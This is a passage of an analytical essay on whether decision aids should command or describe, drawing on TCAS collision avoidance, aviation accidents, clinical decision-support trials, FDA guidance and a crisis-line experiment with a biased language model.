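The 2016 trial may contain two real examples of a smaller error. Two pilots with single-colour bands turned back to their route too early and lost well clear. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the software drew the bands for a drone that handled differently from the simulated one. If so, the bands showed the way back as clear when it wasn't, and both pilots followed them. Two cases are too few to show how often pilots would catch such an error, but they show that leaving the choice to the pilot isn't enough to prevent harm.

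## Command and status displays in airline cockpits

Airliners use both status displays and commands to avoid collisions. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, first shows pilots where other aircraft are. If a collision looks possible, it issues a command such as "Climb, climb". Crews have used TCAS for more than twenty years, so there is far more experience with it than with any experimental display. But the evidence from this experience comes from accidents and routine monitoring, not from comparisons between crews who have commands and similar crews who have only status displays.

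### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

TCAS interrogates the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, tracks their distance and height, and estimates the time left before the closest approach. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air-traffic organisation, describes two kinds of alert. One, the traffic advisory, typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots hear "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow or amber on the traffic display. This is an unusual status message because pilots must not manoeuvre in response to it. It is meant to help them look for the other aircraft and prepare for a command.

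The command is a resolution advisory, which typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot must start to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if TCAS reverses or strengthens the command. An instrument uses red to mark the vertical speeds to avoid and green to mark the required ones, much like the bands on drone displays. Some advisories, announced as "Monitor vertical speed", only rule out certain climb or descent rates, so they are suggestive guidance.

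On short- and medium-haul airliners, crews receive a traffic advisory about once in 14 flights but a resolution advisory only about once in 3,000. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would get a command about every six years, so pilots have to learn the response almost entirely in training. But according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, they train for less common commands, such as a climb through the other aircraft's height, only around 30% of the time.

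### Why pilots should not steer by the traffic display

EUROCONTROL warns pilots against using the traffic display to check a TCAS command, partly because the display can misplace other aircraft by up to 30 degrees. At a range of five nautical miles, a 30-degree error would put the symbol about two and a half miles from the aircraft's true position. The display also doesn't show other crews' intentions, and some aircraft may not appear on it. Errors in direction affect the command much less, because TCAS estimates the risk mainly from distance and height.

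The command also takes account of what the other crew will do. EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) explains that when both aircraft receive resolution advisories, their TCAS units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Suppose two aircraft converge at the same height, and the pilot told to climb sees a third aircraft above and descends instead. That may be a sensible reading of the traffic display, but the other pilot is descending too. Blackwell's argument for preferring a report to a command computed from it doesn't apply here, because the traffic display omits information that the command uses.

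A crew that disobeys its command can also leave the other crew worse protected than if the disobedient aircraft had no TCAS. However, both aircraft received a resolution advisory in only 15.9% of the encounters EUROCONTROL recorded. In the rest, ignoring the command might still have been a bad decision, but there was no coordinated pair of commands to disrupt.

Pilots must obey a resolution advisory even if they think they can see the other aircraft through the window. They may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the other crew may be about to respond to a command of their own. The main exceptions are when obeying would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS.

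Pilots must also obey commands that seem unnecessary. In over two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still have the separation that controllers require when the command sounds. The break-even calculation supports this rule. The most common first command, 64% of the total, is to level off. An unnecessary level-off usually does little harm, while ignoring a necessary one could lead to a collision, so a collision-avoidance command can be worth obeying even if most are false alarms. The icing displays needed to be much more reliable because a wrong message often caused a stall. A TCAS command in the wrong direction could also be disastrous, but a false alarm is a much less serious error.

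### How often pilots follow the command

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 first resolution advisories in a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours in the late 2010s, and EUROCONTROL still uses them for the compliance figures in its 2025 guide.

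The measured rate at which pilots correctly followed commands depends heavily on the scoring method. The stricter method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's going on up there* that, by this method, pilots had correctly followed only 38% of commands after 8 seconds. The other method allowed for a 5-second reaction and a normal rate of acceleration, and it gave rates of 55% after 8 seconds and 54% after 12.

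With a cutoff of 8 seconds, the stricter method fails some acceptable responses. If a pilot in level flight is commanded to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds at the standard acceleration to reach that rate, after the permitted 5-second delay. An acceptable response can therefore take 8.1 seconds and fail the test.

IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, publicised the stricter figures, including a finding that 34% of aircraft moved opposite to the command. Some of these pilots may already have been correcting their vertical speed. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when the pilot received a descend command would still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after 8 seconds, even if the pilot responded exactly as prescribed.

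Pilots still failed to follow nearly half of the commands correctly on the more lenient measure. These failures include responses in the right direction that were too weak or too strong, so not all of them were refusals to obey. The radar timings could also be off by about four seconds. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, business and military crews.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply. EUROCONTROL's guide lists three main reasons pilots ignore commands or do the opposite: they misunderstand the command, give priority to a controller or choose their own manoeuvre. Clearer commands would help with misunderstandings, and clearer rules on whether to follow the command or the controller would help when the two conflict. Only when pilots choose their own manoeuvre does their response suggest that they may be putting too much weight on their own view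 of the traffic.

An experiment gives some evidence on that third cause. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, but a training programme was effective. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, but on average they complied for 96.6% of the advisory's duration. Counting any lapse as a failure can therefore make pilots seem much less compliant than they are.

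As in the drone trials, compliance rates alone don't show whether pilots rely on the commands appropriately, because they don't separate right commands from wrong ones. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed with more vertical distance between them when pilots followed the commands correctly. But pilots who complied may have faced different situations from those who didn't. For example, a pilot is more likely to respond badly in a difficult encounter, and the difficulty itself could reduce the distance.

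On about 0.6% of the recorded flights, TCAS was in a mode that gives traffic advisories, which are status information, but no resolution advisories, which are commands. EUROCONTROL believes that most of these crews had selected this mode by mistake. Resolution advisories occurred only once in about 7,250 flight hours. If 0.6% of the nine million hours were flown in this mode, they would contain only about seven encounters serious enough for a command, which is far too few to compare the safety of flights with and without commands.

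### Two conflicting commands at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to the German accident investigators (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet. Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. They had just begun descending when TCAS commanded them to climb and the 757 crew to descend.

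The 757 crew obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, according to the BFU transcript, one crew member said, "It says 'climb'", and another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down". The controller then repeated the instruction to descend. Learmount, reporting on the investigation for FlightGlobal, suggests this may have confirmed the crew's decision. The crew kept descending despite a further TCAS command to increase their climb, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

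MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation blog article, quotes the BFU's conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller's plan might also have worked if the 757 had stayed at 36,000 feet, since the Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet. The collision happened because the crews followed different sources of commands. It is therefore poor evidence for choosing between command and status displays, but it shows that operators need to know which command to follow when two conflict.

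The rules did not make this clear at the time. According to MiGFlug, a TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller came first. The BFU recommended that the rules clearly give priority to TCAS, and Japanese investigators made the same request after a near-collision in 2001. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its rules so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

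A pilot who receives conflicting commands from TCAS and a controller now follows TCAS and tells the controller, "Unable, TCAS RA". Once the pilot has reported the TCAS command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Giving TCAS priority is reasonable because the system updates its assessment every second and can coordinate the two aircraft. The controller often doesn't know about a TCAS command until the pilot reports it.

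### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

A clear rule about which command to follow doesn't help if the pilot misunderstands the command. TCAS version 7.0 sometimes announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". This always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the words did not convey that. The pilot had to read the required speed from an instrument, which could show 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute.

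Drozdowski reports in a EUROCONTROL bulletin that monitoring found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots responded to this advisory by increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it, and so moved towards the other aircraft's height faster. EUROCONTROL's *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (2007) examined a proposal to replace the four versions of the advisory with a single command, "Level off, level off". Version 7.1 adopted the change.

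"Adjust vertical speed" was phrased as a command but left out the most important part of the action, which was whether to increase or reduce the speed. Even a pilot who fully believed the command had to work that out. A command saves the pilot this step only if it names the action, as "Level off" does without requiring the pilot to read a number.

The new wording didn't prevent every mistake. A later EUROCONTROL bulletin describes pilots who overreacted to "Level off" by reversing their climb or descent, which could bring them into conflict with a third aircraft. Unlike pilots who made the old error, they at least began by changing their vertical speed in the right direction.

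The size of the improvement is harder to establish. Twenty-three cases a year is a count of known errors, and a fair comparison would need the percentage of each type of command that pilots flew incorrectly. The manoeuvre also changed along with the wording. Every such command now requires level flight, whereas some of the old ones allowed a slower climb or descent, so pilots may make fewer mistakes partly because the new manoeuvre is simpler.

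### The flight director on Air France 447

Pilots also use a command display called a flight director during ordinary flight. Its bars lie over the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level. The pilot steers so that the aircraft symbol lines up with the bars.

On many recent Airbus aircraft, the flight director can also guide the pilot through a TCAS command, or the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. On Airbus aircraft without this function, the pilot turns the flight director off when a resolution advisory sounds, because its bars would still guide the pilot to the planned altitude and could conflict with the TCAS command.

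On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 lost reliable airspeed readings over the South Atlantic after ice blocked its speed probes. The pilot at the controls kept pulling back on the stick. The French investigators, the BEA, found that this stalled the aircraft and prevented recovery, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012).

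As that title indicates, the flight director's bars called for the nose to go up. According to a comment quoted in a pilots' forum discussion between aircarver and henra (2012), when the flight director came back after disengaging, it took the aircraft's current vertical speed as its target. If the aircraft were climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, the bars would direct the pilot to maintain that climb. A forum is a weak source, but if this explanation is right, the bars were directing the pilot to continue his own error. Like the wrong icing message that fits a pilot's training, this kind of mistake is hard to notice because it agrees with what the pilot is already doing.

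The flight data recorder did not record the flight director's behaviour, so the investigators had to reconstruct what the bars had shown, as AIN explains. Even a perfect reconstruction could show only that the pilot's movements matched the bars at certain times. He might have been following them, or he might have pulled back for another reason, such as believing that the aircraft was flying too fast. This evidence therefore does not support the word "slavishly" in AIN's title.

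The BEA recommended changes to the command display and the status information around it. According to Agarwal, it wanted European regulators to have the design of the flight director reviewed, so that in a stall the flight director would either switch off permanently or show "appropriate orders". Aviation Safety reports that the BEA also recommended alerting pilots when the flight director disengages and re-engages. The BEA also asked regulators to consider a direct display of the angle of attack, because the crew had no such reading and never formally identified the stall.

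A status message can mislead a pilot by stopping as well as by naming the wrong condition. The aircraft's stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and the readings were that low for much of the descent. A pilot who lowered the nose and gained speed could therefore set the warning off again, as if the correct action had caused the stall. The BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low speeds.

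The Überlingen and Air France 447 accidents show ways commands can fail, but not how often commands do harm, because a flight saved by a command usually produces no accident report. EUROCONTROL cites a computer model in which the TCAS logic reduces the risk of a mid-air collision to 4.9% of what it would otherwise be. On that estimate, TCAS would prevent about 95 of every 100 collisions that would otherwise happen, but investigators would see only the other five, which could make TCAS seem dangerous. The model is theoretical and leaves out failures such as poor tracking, so the true benefit may be smaller. It also compares TCAS with having no collision-avoidance system, so even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much of the benefit pilots could get from status displays alone.

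### Alerts for runway collisions

TCAS gives pilots no commands close to the ground, because it suppresses resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. Honeywell's SURF-A, a new system for preventing runway collisions, gives a status message rather than a command. It uses satellite positioning and the positions that other aircraft broadcast to alert pilots about 30 and 15 seconds before a possible impact, according to a company announcement (Kress, 2026).

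Reuters' *Airport runway close calls spur hopes for wider adoption of cockpit alert* (2025) describes a test in which a Boeing 757 was about to land when the system announced "Traffic on runway!" A smaller jet was on the runway, and the pilot went around, abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. The alert described the traffic and left the pilot to choose the response. AIN's *Honeywell Expands Runway Safety Toolset with Surf-A* (2025) lists older Honeywell runway alerts that also mostly describe a condition, such as "On taxiway", "Too high" and "Long landing".

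The main American safety recommendations for cockpit traffic alerts don't specify whether the alert should also command a go-around. The FAA's *Runway Safety Alerting Subgroup Recommendation Report* (2024) lists a recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, for a cockpit system that alerts crews to traffic on a runway or taxiway, or on approach to land. In its summary, the subgroup asks the FAA to speed up certification of collision alerts and then require them on newly built airliners.

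Manufacturers have therefore had to choose for themselves. Kress reports that in 2026 Honeywell announced Aeromexico's intention to install SURF-A on its fleet of more than 100 Boeing 737s, and that Honeywell Aerospace expected certification by the end of the year. Airbus, Boeing and the avionics company ACSS were also working on runway alerts in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal. Aviation Week's *Honeywell Surf-A Retrofits Could Reduce Runway Collision Risk* reports that, for aircraft with more capable displays, Honeywell plans a version that also shows the traffic on a moving map of the airport. The map would give pilots another way to check the alert, though they might have little time to look at it.

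A good reason to describe runway traffic instead of ordering a manoeuvre is that SURF-A works during taxi, take-off and landing, and the same traffic may require a different action in each. A taxiing pilot can stop, a landing pilot can usually go around, and a pilot on a take-off run may have to brake, or continue if the aircraft is already too fast to stop. A system that issued commands would have to determine which of these was safe. It could also send a landing aircraft up into the path of one taking off. In February 2023, a landing FedEx Boeing 767 and a departing Southwest 737 came within seconds of colliding at Austin, an incident Honeywell recreated for its demonstration.

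For a pilot who is landing, the choice is simpler, and the command "Go around" might save time. The demonstrations can't show whether it would, because the test crews knew what the system was for and were probably expecting an alert, and the published accounts don't describe a comparison with a go-around command. A tired crew hearing the alert for the first time might take longer to decide what to do.

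Pilots may also receive TCAS-style commands closer to the runway. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a bill that would require the FAA to study lower altitude limits for advisories in ACAS Xa, a newer collision-avoidance system. IATA, the airlines' association, already advises pilots to go around if a resolution advisory requires a climb while the aircraft is set up for landing. With a lower limit, some landing pilots would in effect be ordered to go around, although the command would be for traffic in the air, not on the runway.

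## Clinical trials of risk estimates and treatment recommendations

Doctors often receive status information as a risk estimate, such as a 60% chance that a patient will vomit after surgery. A trained pilot who reads "ice on the tailplane" knows which recovery to use, but a doctor who reads "60%" still has to decide whether that risk justifies a drug, and how many drugs to give. A recommendation covers both decisions, so it may help doctors more than it helps pilots. The best evidence that it does comes from two studies at a university hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands.

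### Showing the risk without a recommendation

Anaesthetists can give patients drugs called antiemetics during surgery to prevent nausea and vomiting afterwards. *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (Kappen, Moons and colleagues, 2014) tested whether anaesthetists would use these drugs better if they knew each patient's risk. A program calculated the risk from seven facts, including the patient's age, sex and history of motion sickness, and displayed it on the anaesthetist's screen during the operation. The anaesthetists also attended sessions about the program and the drugs, but nobody told them how many drugs to give at a particular risk.

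Kappen and colleagues randomised 79 anaesthetists instead of individual patients, because a doctor who learned from the displayed risks might also treat other patients differently. After excluding doctors who treated fewer than 50 patients in the trial, they compared 31 doctors who saw the risks (5,471 patients) with 26 who worked as usual (6,142 patients).

The estimates led doctors to give more drugs to high-risk patients and fewer to low-risk patients. But 41% of patients whose doctors saw the estimates had nausea or vomiting within 24 hours, compared with 43% of the other doctors' patients, and the difference was not statistically significant.

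The table gives results for some of the ten risk groups. The averages for drugs are calculated from the trial's rounded percentages. They count the choice of an intravenous anaesthetic, which causes less nausea, as a drug.

| Predicted risk | Drugs per patient, usual care | Drugs per patient, risk shown | Nausea or vomiting, usual care | Nausea or vomiting, risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
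| 37–42% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

The average number of drugs per patient rose by only about 0.1, although Kappen and colleagues' statistical model gives a rate ratio of 2.0, which suggests that doctors doubled their use. When planning the trial, Kappen and colleagues assumed that each drug would prevent a quarter of the nausea that would otherwise occur. On that assumption, the extra drugs across all ten risk groups would lower the overall rate of nausea by about 2 percentage points, but the trial had a good chance of detecting only a fall of about 10 points or more. Doctors responded to the risk estimates, but probably too weakly to make a visible difference to patients, so the result doesn't show that the estimates are useless.

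It is harder to explain why the rate hardly changed in the highest-risk group. These patients received an average of about half a drug more, which should have reduced their rate from 69% to about 60%. Kappen and colleagues suggest that the drugs may work less well in ordinary practice than in earlier trials, which often studied narrower groups of patients. The risk estimates were also only moderately accurate. In pairs of patients where only one became ill, the program assigned that patient the higher risk about 68% of the time.

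### Adding the recommendation

In *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) added a treatment recommendation to the risk estimate. They studied 1,483 inpatients, comparing those treated before the change with those treated after it.

Anaesthetists now gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs. The odds of nausea or vomiting fell by 40% overall and by 55% among high-risk patients. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been ill, as in the first trial's usual-care group, a 40% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 31%.

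This is a large benefit, but the second study is weaker evidence than the first because it had no randomised control group. Anything else that changed at the hospital between the two periods could have contributed. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, point out one such change themselves: 34 of the 42 attending anaesthetists in the second study had taken part in the first and had since received its results. A doctor who learns that slightly more medication made no difference may decide to give much more, even without a recommendation on the screen.

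Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation is the likely cause, because the extra drugs and the fall in nausea were concentrated in high-risk patients. That argument rules out a trend affecting all patients equally. It is weaker against the possibility that doctors had learned from the first trial, since that trial was also about giving more drugs to high-risk patients.

The size of the improvement is another reason for caution. If each drug prevents a quarter of cases, an average of half an extra drug per patient should reduce a rate of 43% to about 37%, not 31%. The study's margin of error includes this smaller benefit, so the true effect may be smaller than reported. In the first trial, the highest-risk patients also received about half a drug more but hardly benefited. The recommendation may have helped doctors choose the right patients or combinations of drugs, but the comparison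 doesn't establish this.

The second study also tested a combined display, because the risk remained on the screen. Its results support adding a command to a status display. They don't show that a command alone would work as well or that doctors would accept it. A better test would randomly assign doctors to see the risk, the recommendation or both during the same period.

### Why the estimate was hard to use

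After the first trial, Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2016) interviewed eight of the anaesthetists for *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*. The doctors mostly used intuition to decide about antiemetics. Those who had seen the risk estimates said they used them but couldn't explain how. A numerical estimate is hard to combine with intuition, especially during an operation, when the doctor has more urgent things to think about.

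The doctors also didn't consider nausea very important, and some underestimated how common it was. One senior anaesthetist in the usual-care group guessed that it affected perhaps one patient in ten, when the true rate in that group was 43%. A risk estimate corrects this kind of mistake but doesn't necessarily persuade the doctor that nausea is worth treating. A recommendation also conveys that other experts think it is.

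Doctors who had worked with the estimates expected they would usually follow a recommendation if the program gave one. Those who had worked without estimates thought a recommendation would add little. Perhaps doctors have to try using a probability before they notice how much work it leaves them, but eight interviews are too few to establish this.

A third complaint was that the program didn't weigh the drugs' benefits against their risks. Some antiemetics can disturb the heart's rhythm or raise blood sugar, which matters more for some patients than for others. A recommendation doesn't fully solve this problem, because it applies one rule to everyone with the same predicted risk. The doctor still has to notice when that rule is wrong for a particular patient, such as one with a heart condition.

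Someone must also choose the rule. Kappen and colleagues conclude in the 2015 study that a hospital that wants to eliminate nausea after surgery would have to recommend drugs at lower levels of risk and accept that more patients will receive them. Zeiser worries about this kind of value judgement. It seems fairly harmless here, since most patients would probably accept a small risk from a drug to avoid vomiting, but it would be much more controversial for a treatment with serious side effects.

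### Reviews of many trials

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto et al., 2005) reviewed many trials to find features that distinguished successful systems from unsuccessful ones. Systems were more likely to improve practice if they gave a recommendation rather than just an assessment. The review has influenced designers. For example, *Quality of prenatal and maternal care* compares the features of software for clinics in rural sub-Saharan Africa with Kawamoto's list of success factors.

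But the review compares different systems in different clinics, so the recommendations may not be why some systems succeeded. Recommendations are easier to write for simple decisions, such as giving an overdue vaccine, than for complicated ones, such as treating a patient with several diseases. Doctors are also more likely to get simple decisions right. Systems with recommendations could therefore have succeeded more often even if the recommendations had no effect.

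Roshanov and colleagues (2013) carried out a later meta-regression, an analysis that relates the results of many trials to the features of the systems they tested. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (2018) compares its findings with theirs. Roshanov and colleagues found more success when systems advised patients as well as clinicians, and when clinicians had to confirm that they agreed with the advice or give a reason for rejecting it. They did not find more success when advice was automatic, although other reviews did. These findings neither confirm nor refute Kawamoto's association between recommendations and success, which remains plausible but not firmly established.

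Having to write a reason for rejecting advice makes it harder to reject, much like the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. This may prompt some doctors to reconsider and correct a mistake, but others may accept advice they doubt to save typing. Both responses raise the rate of agreement, but only the first improves decisions.

The 2018 review of 66 trials found small to large improvements in how closely clinicians followed recommended practice, but little or no difference in patients' outcomes. It notes that the trials may have been unable to detect small but worthwhile benefits. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of electronic guideline-based implementation systems in ambulatory care settings*, also found no evidence that patients did better, and noted that few trials had measured this. The first Utrecht trial shows why measuring patients' outcomes matters, since a study that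 counted only prescriptions would have reported a success.

### Why these results and the icing results can both hold

In the icing simulator, displays that were often wrong caused stalls, and command displays did more harm than status displays. The medical results are compatible with this because they mostly concern how to get doctors to act on advice that is generally good.

Measuring how often doctors follow recommended practice can make commands look better than they are. Suppose an aid recommends a drug for 100 patients, of whom it would help 90 and harm 10. If doctors follow 80% of the recommendations, regardless of which patients the drug would harm, the drug helps 72 patients and harms 8. If they see only a risk estimate and give the drug to half of the patients, also regardless of harm, it helps 45 and harms 5. In a trial that measured adherence, the recommendation would score 80%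 and the estimate 50%, with the 8 harmed patients counted as successes. The recommendation is better only if helping 27 more patients outweighs harming 3 more. The case for it would be weaker if the estimate also helped doctors to recognise some of the patients whom the drug would harm.

The second Utrecht study avoids part of this problem because it measured nausea as well as prescribing. But the nausea rate doesn't show how many patients had side effects from a drug they didn't need.

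Mistakes also do much less harm in Utrecht than in the icing simulator. If 100 patients each have a 60% risk of nausea and a drug prevents a quarter of cases, treating all of them spares 15 patients and doesn't help the other 85. The recommendation may still be good if the drug is safe, and participants in the first trial reported no adverse events. As with a TCAS command to level off, an unnecessary response usually does little harm.

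The Utrecht program took its recommendations largely from international guidelines, which are based on trials of the drugs in many patients. Such advice can help patients on average even if the program can't predict which of them will become ill, whereas an icing command applies to one aircraft and is either right or wrong.

Neither Utrecht study deliberately gave doctors wrong estimates or recommendations, so the two studies can't show which form is safer when the program fails. An experiment on calls to a crisis hotline did give clinicians deliberately biased advice, which is unusual. Without more studies like it, the medical evidence supports recommendations where the advice is sound and doctors are doing too little, but offers much less guidance on aids whose advice may be badly wrong.

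### How US regulators treat recommendations

In the United States, the form of an aid's output helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes two of the criteria for this exemption. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional (the third criterion), and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for the recommendations and so not have to rely mainly on the software (the fourth).

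The current guidance on these criteria is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for such substantial changes. It revises a 2022 version as follows:

| Output or use | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options | Could be exempt | Can still be exempt |
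| Single recommendation | Not exempt | FDA intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score | Not exempt | No longer strictly excluded |
| Time-critical decision | Failed the third criterion | No longer fails that criterion for this reason |

The 2022 guidance favoured a list of options, which leaves the final choice to the doctor. It excluded risk scores as well as single recommendations, so it did not simply favour status displays over commands. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines clearly supported one treatment. Such a list gives the doctor no real choice, and a poor option might do harm if someone picks it.

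Lawyers describe the FDA's new position on single recommendations differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says software that gives a single recommendation can now count as exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has kept its reading of the law and has only chosen not to enforce it in these cases. On this account, the software may still legally be a device. The FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so developers can't be sure which recommendations qualify.

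The change for urgent decisions is also limited. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* reports that the FDA no longer treats time-critical decision-making as a reason for software to fail the third criterion, and JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* adds that the FDA also removed a discussion of automation bias under that criterion. But Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the changes for time-critical software as "subtle". According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can be exempt, while software that predicts an imminent event is still a regulated device. Urgency also matters for the fourth criterion, because a doctor with only seconds to act has little chance to review the basis for a recommendation.

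Under these rules, a developer can still sell software that gives a single recommendation in an emergency, but may have to meet the requirements for a medical device first. This is a sensible way to treat such commands if the regulatory process establishes how reliable they are.

The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is less reassuring. It suits a case like nausea after surgery if the guidelines clearly favour one treatment, but it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, just as it didn't in the icing simulator. If medical software may get the diagnosis wrong, most of the protection has to come from the fourth criterion, which works only if doctors have the time and are willing to check.

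## How AI assistants phrase advice and how people respond

An AI assistant can describe and direct in the same answer. It might tell someone with a swollen ankle that pain when the bone is pressed can mean a fracture, and then say "get an X-ray today". Developers can shift the balance between description and instruction through training, and users can shift it by asking a different question. The crisis-hotline experiment compared the two directly by showing some people a description and others an instruction, both based on the same kind of language model output.

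### Flags and instructions on a crisis line

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Each person read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and for each chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summaries described the man as white or African-American and whether they mentioned that he was Muslim.

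About a fifth of the respondents decided without AI. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-2, an early language model that Adam and colleagues had trained further to produce two versions. The biased version was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, while the unbiased version treated the groups alike. Some respondents saw the suggestion worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). If the model suggested medical help, respondents given instructions were told to send it, and those given flags saw no flag.

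The table shows how strongly a suggestion to call the police affected decisions. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. If a clinician would otherwise call the police 30% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%, and one of 0.87 lowers it to about 27%.

| Respondents and model | Odds ratio, instruction | Odds ratio, flag | Approximate p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
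| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 | Below 0.001 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 | 0.001 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 | Below 0.001 |

Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and did not report a direct test between the two styles. The last column is a rough calculation from their published confidence intervals. It supports their claim that people follow instructions more than flags, although the evidence is weaker for clinicians using the unbiased model.

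Their more striking claim is that flags kept a biased model from making people's decisions biased. Without AI, respondents were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men than for others. With instructions from the biased model, they were significantly more likely to do so, and with flags they were not. The same rough calculation gives a less uniform picture when it compares the two styles directly:

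| Respondents using the biased model | Odds ratio for calling the police, instruction | Odds ratio for calling the police, flag | Approximate p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 1.54 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 1.49 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.55 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 1.72 | 0.83 | 0.003 |

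All four differences favour flags, so the overall pattern is fairly convincing. But the experiment doesn't establish that flags reduced racial disparity among clinicians, because a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

### Whether the flags helped people judge

People can avoid bad advice by judging it well or by ignoring all advice, though ignoring it all means they also miss the good advice. Non-experts seem to have mostly ignored the flags, since even flags from the unbiased model had no significant effect on them.

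The clinicians' results are more encouraging. They followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but did not follow the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the flags left them room to use their own judgement. By the same rough calculation, the difference between the two odds ratios (1.57 and 0.87) has a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

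The comparison also gave instructions more chance than flags to influence people. The odds ratios compare calls for which the model suggested the police with calls for which it suggested medical help. An explicit instruction to send medical help could widen the difference between them by discouraging people from calling the police. A missing flag is a much weaker message, and a respondent might not notice it. A fairer test would have displayed "our model found no sign of a risk of violence" on the unflagged calls.

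Each flag corresponded to one instruction, but the experiment differs from the one-to-one case, in which an ideal decision maker would act identically on either message. The flag didn't specify how large the risk was, while the instruction implied that it was large enough to justify calling the police. A respondent could believe the flag and still reasonably send medical help. The instruction included a value judgement that the flag left to the respondent, and part of its extra influence may have come from that judgement instead of from the wording.

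The results can't be used to calculate a break-even reliability, because Adam and colleagues measured how the model's suggestions changed decisions but didn't report which calls needed the police. Their "unbiased" model treated groups equally but could still have been wrong about individual callers, so following it less often might have made decisions better or worse.

They also mention that stating a man's race and religion outright may not trigger the implicit biases that a name, voice or photograph would, so the absence of bias without AI may be partly due to how they wrote the summaries. GPT-2's output appeared as one fixed sentence, whereas a current assistant can give reasons and answer objections.

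### Withholding the recommendation

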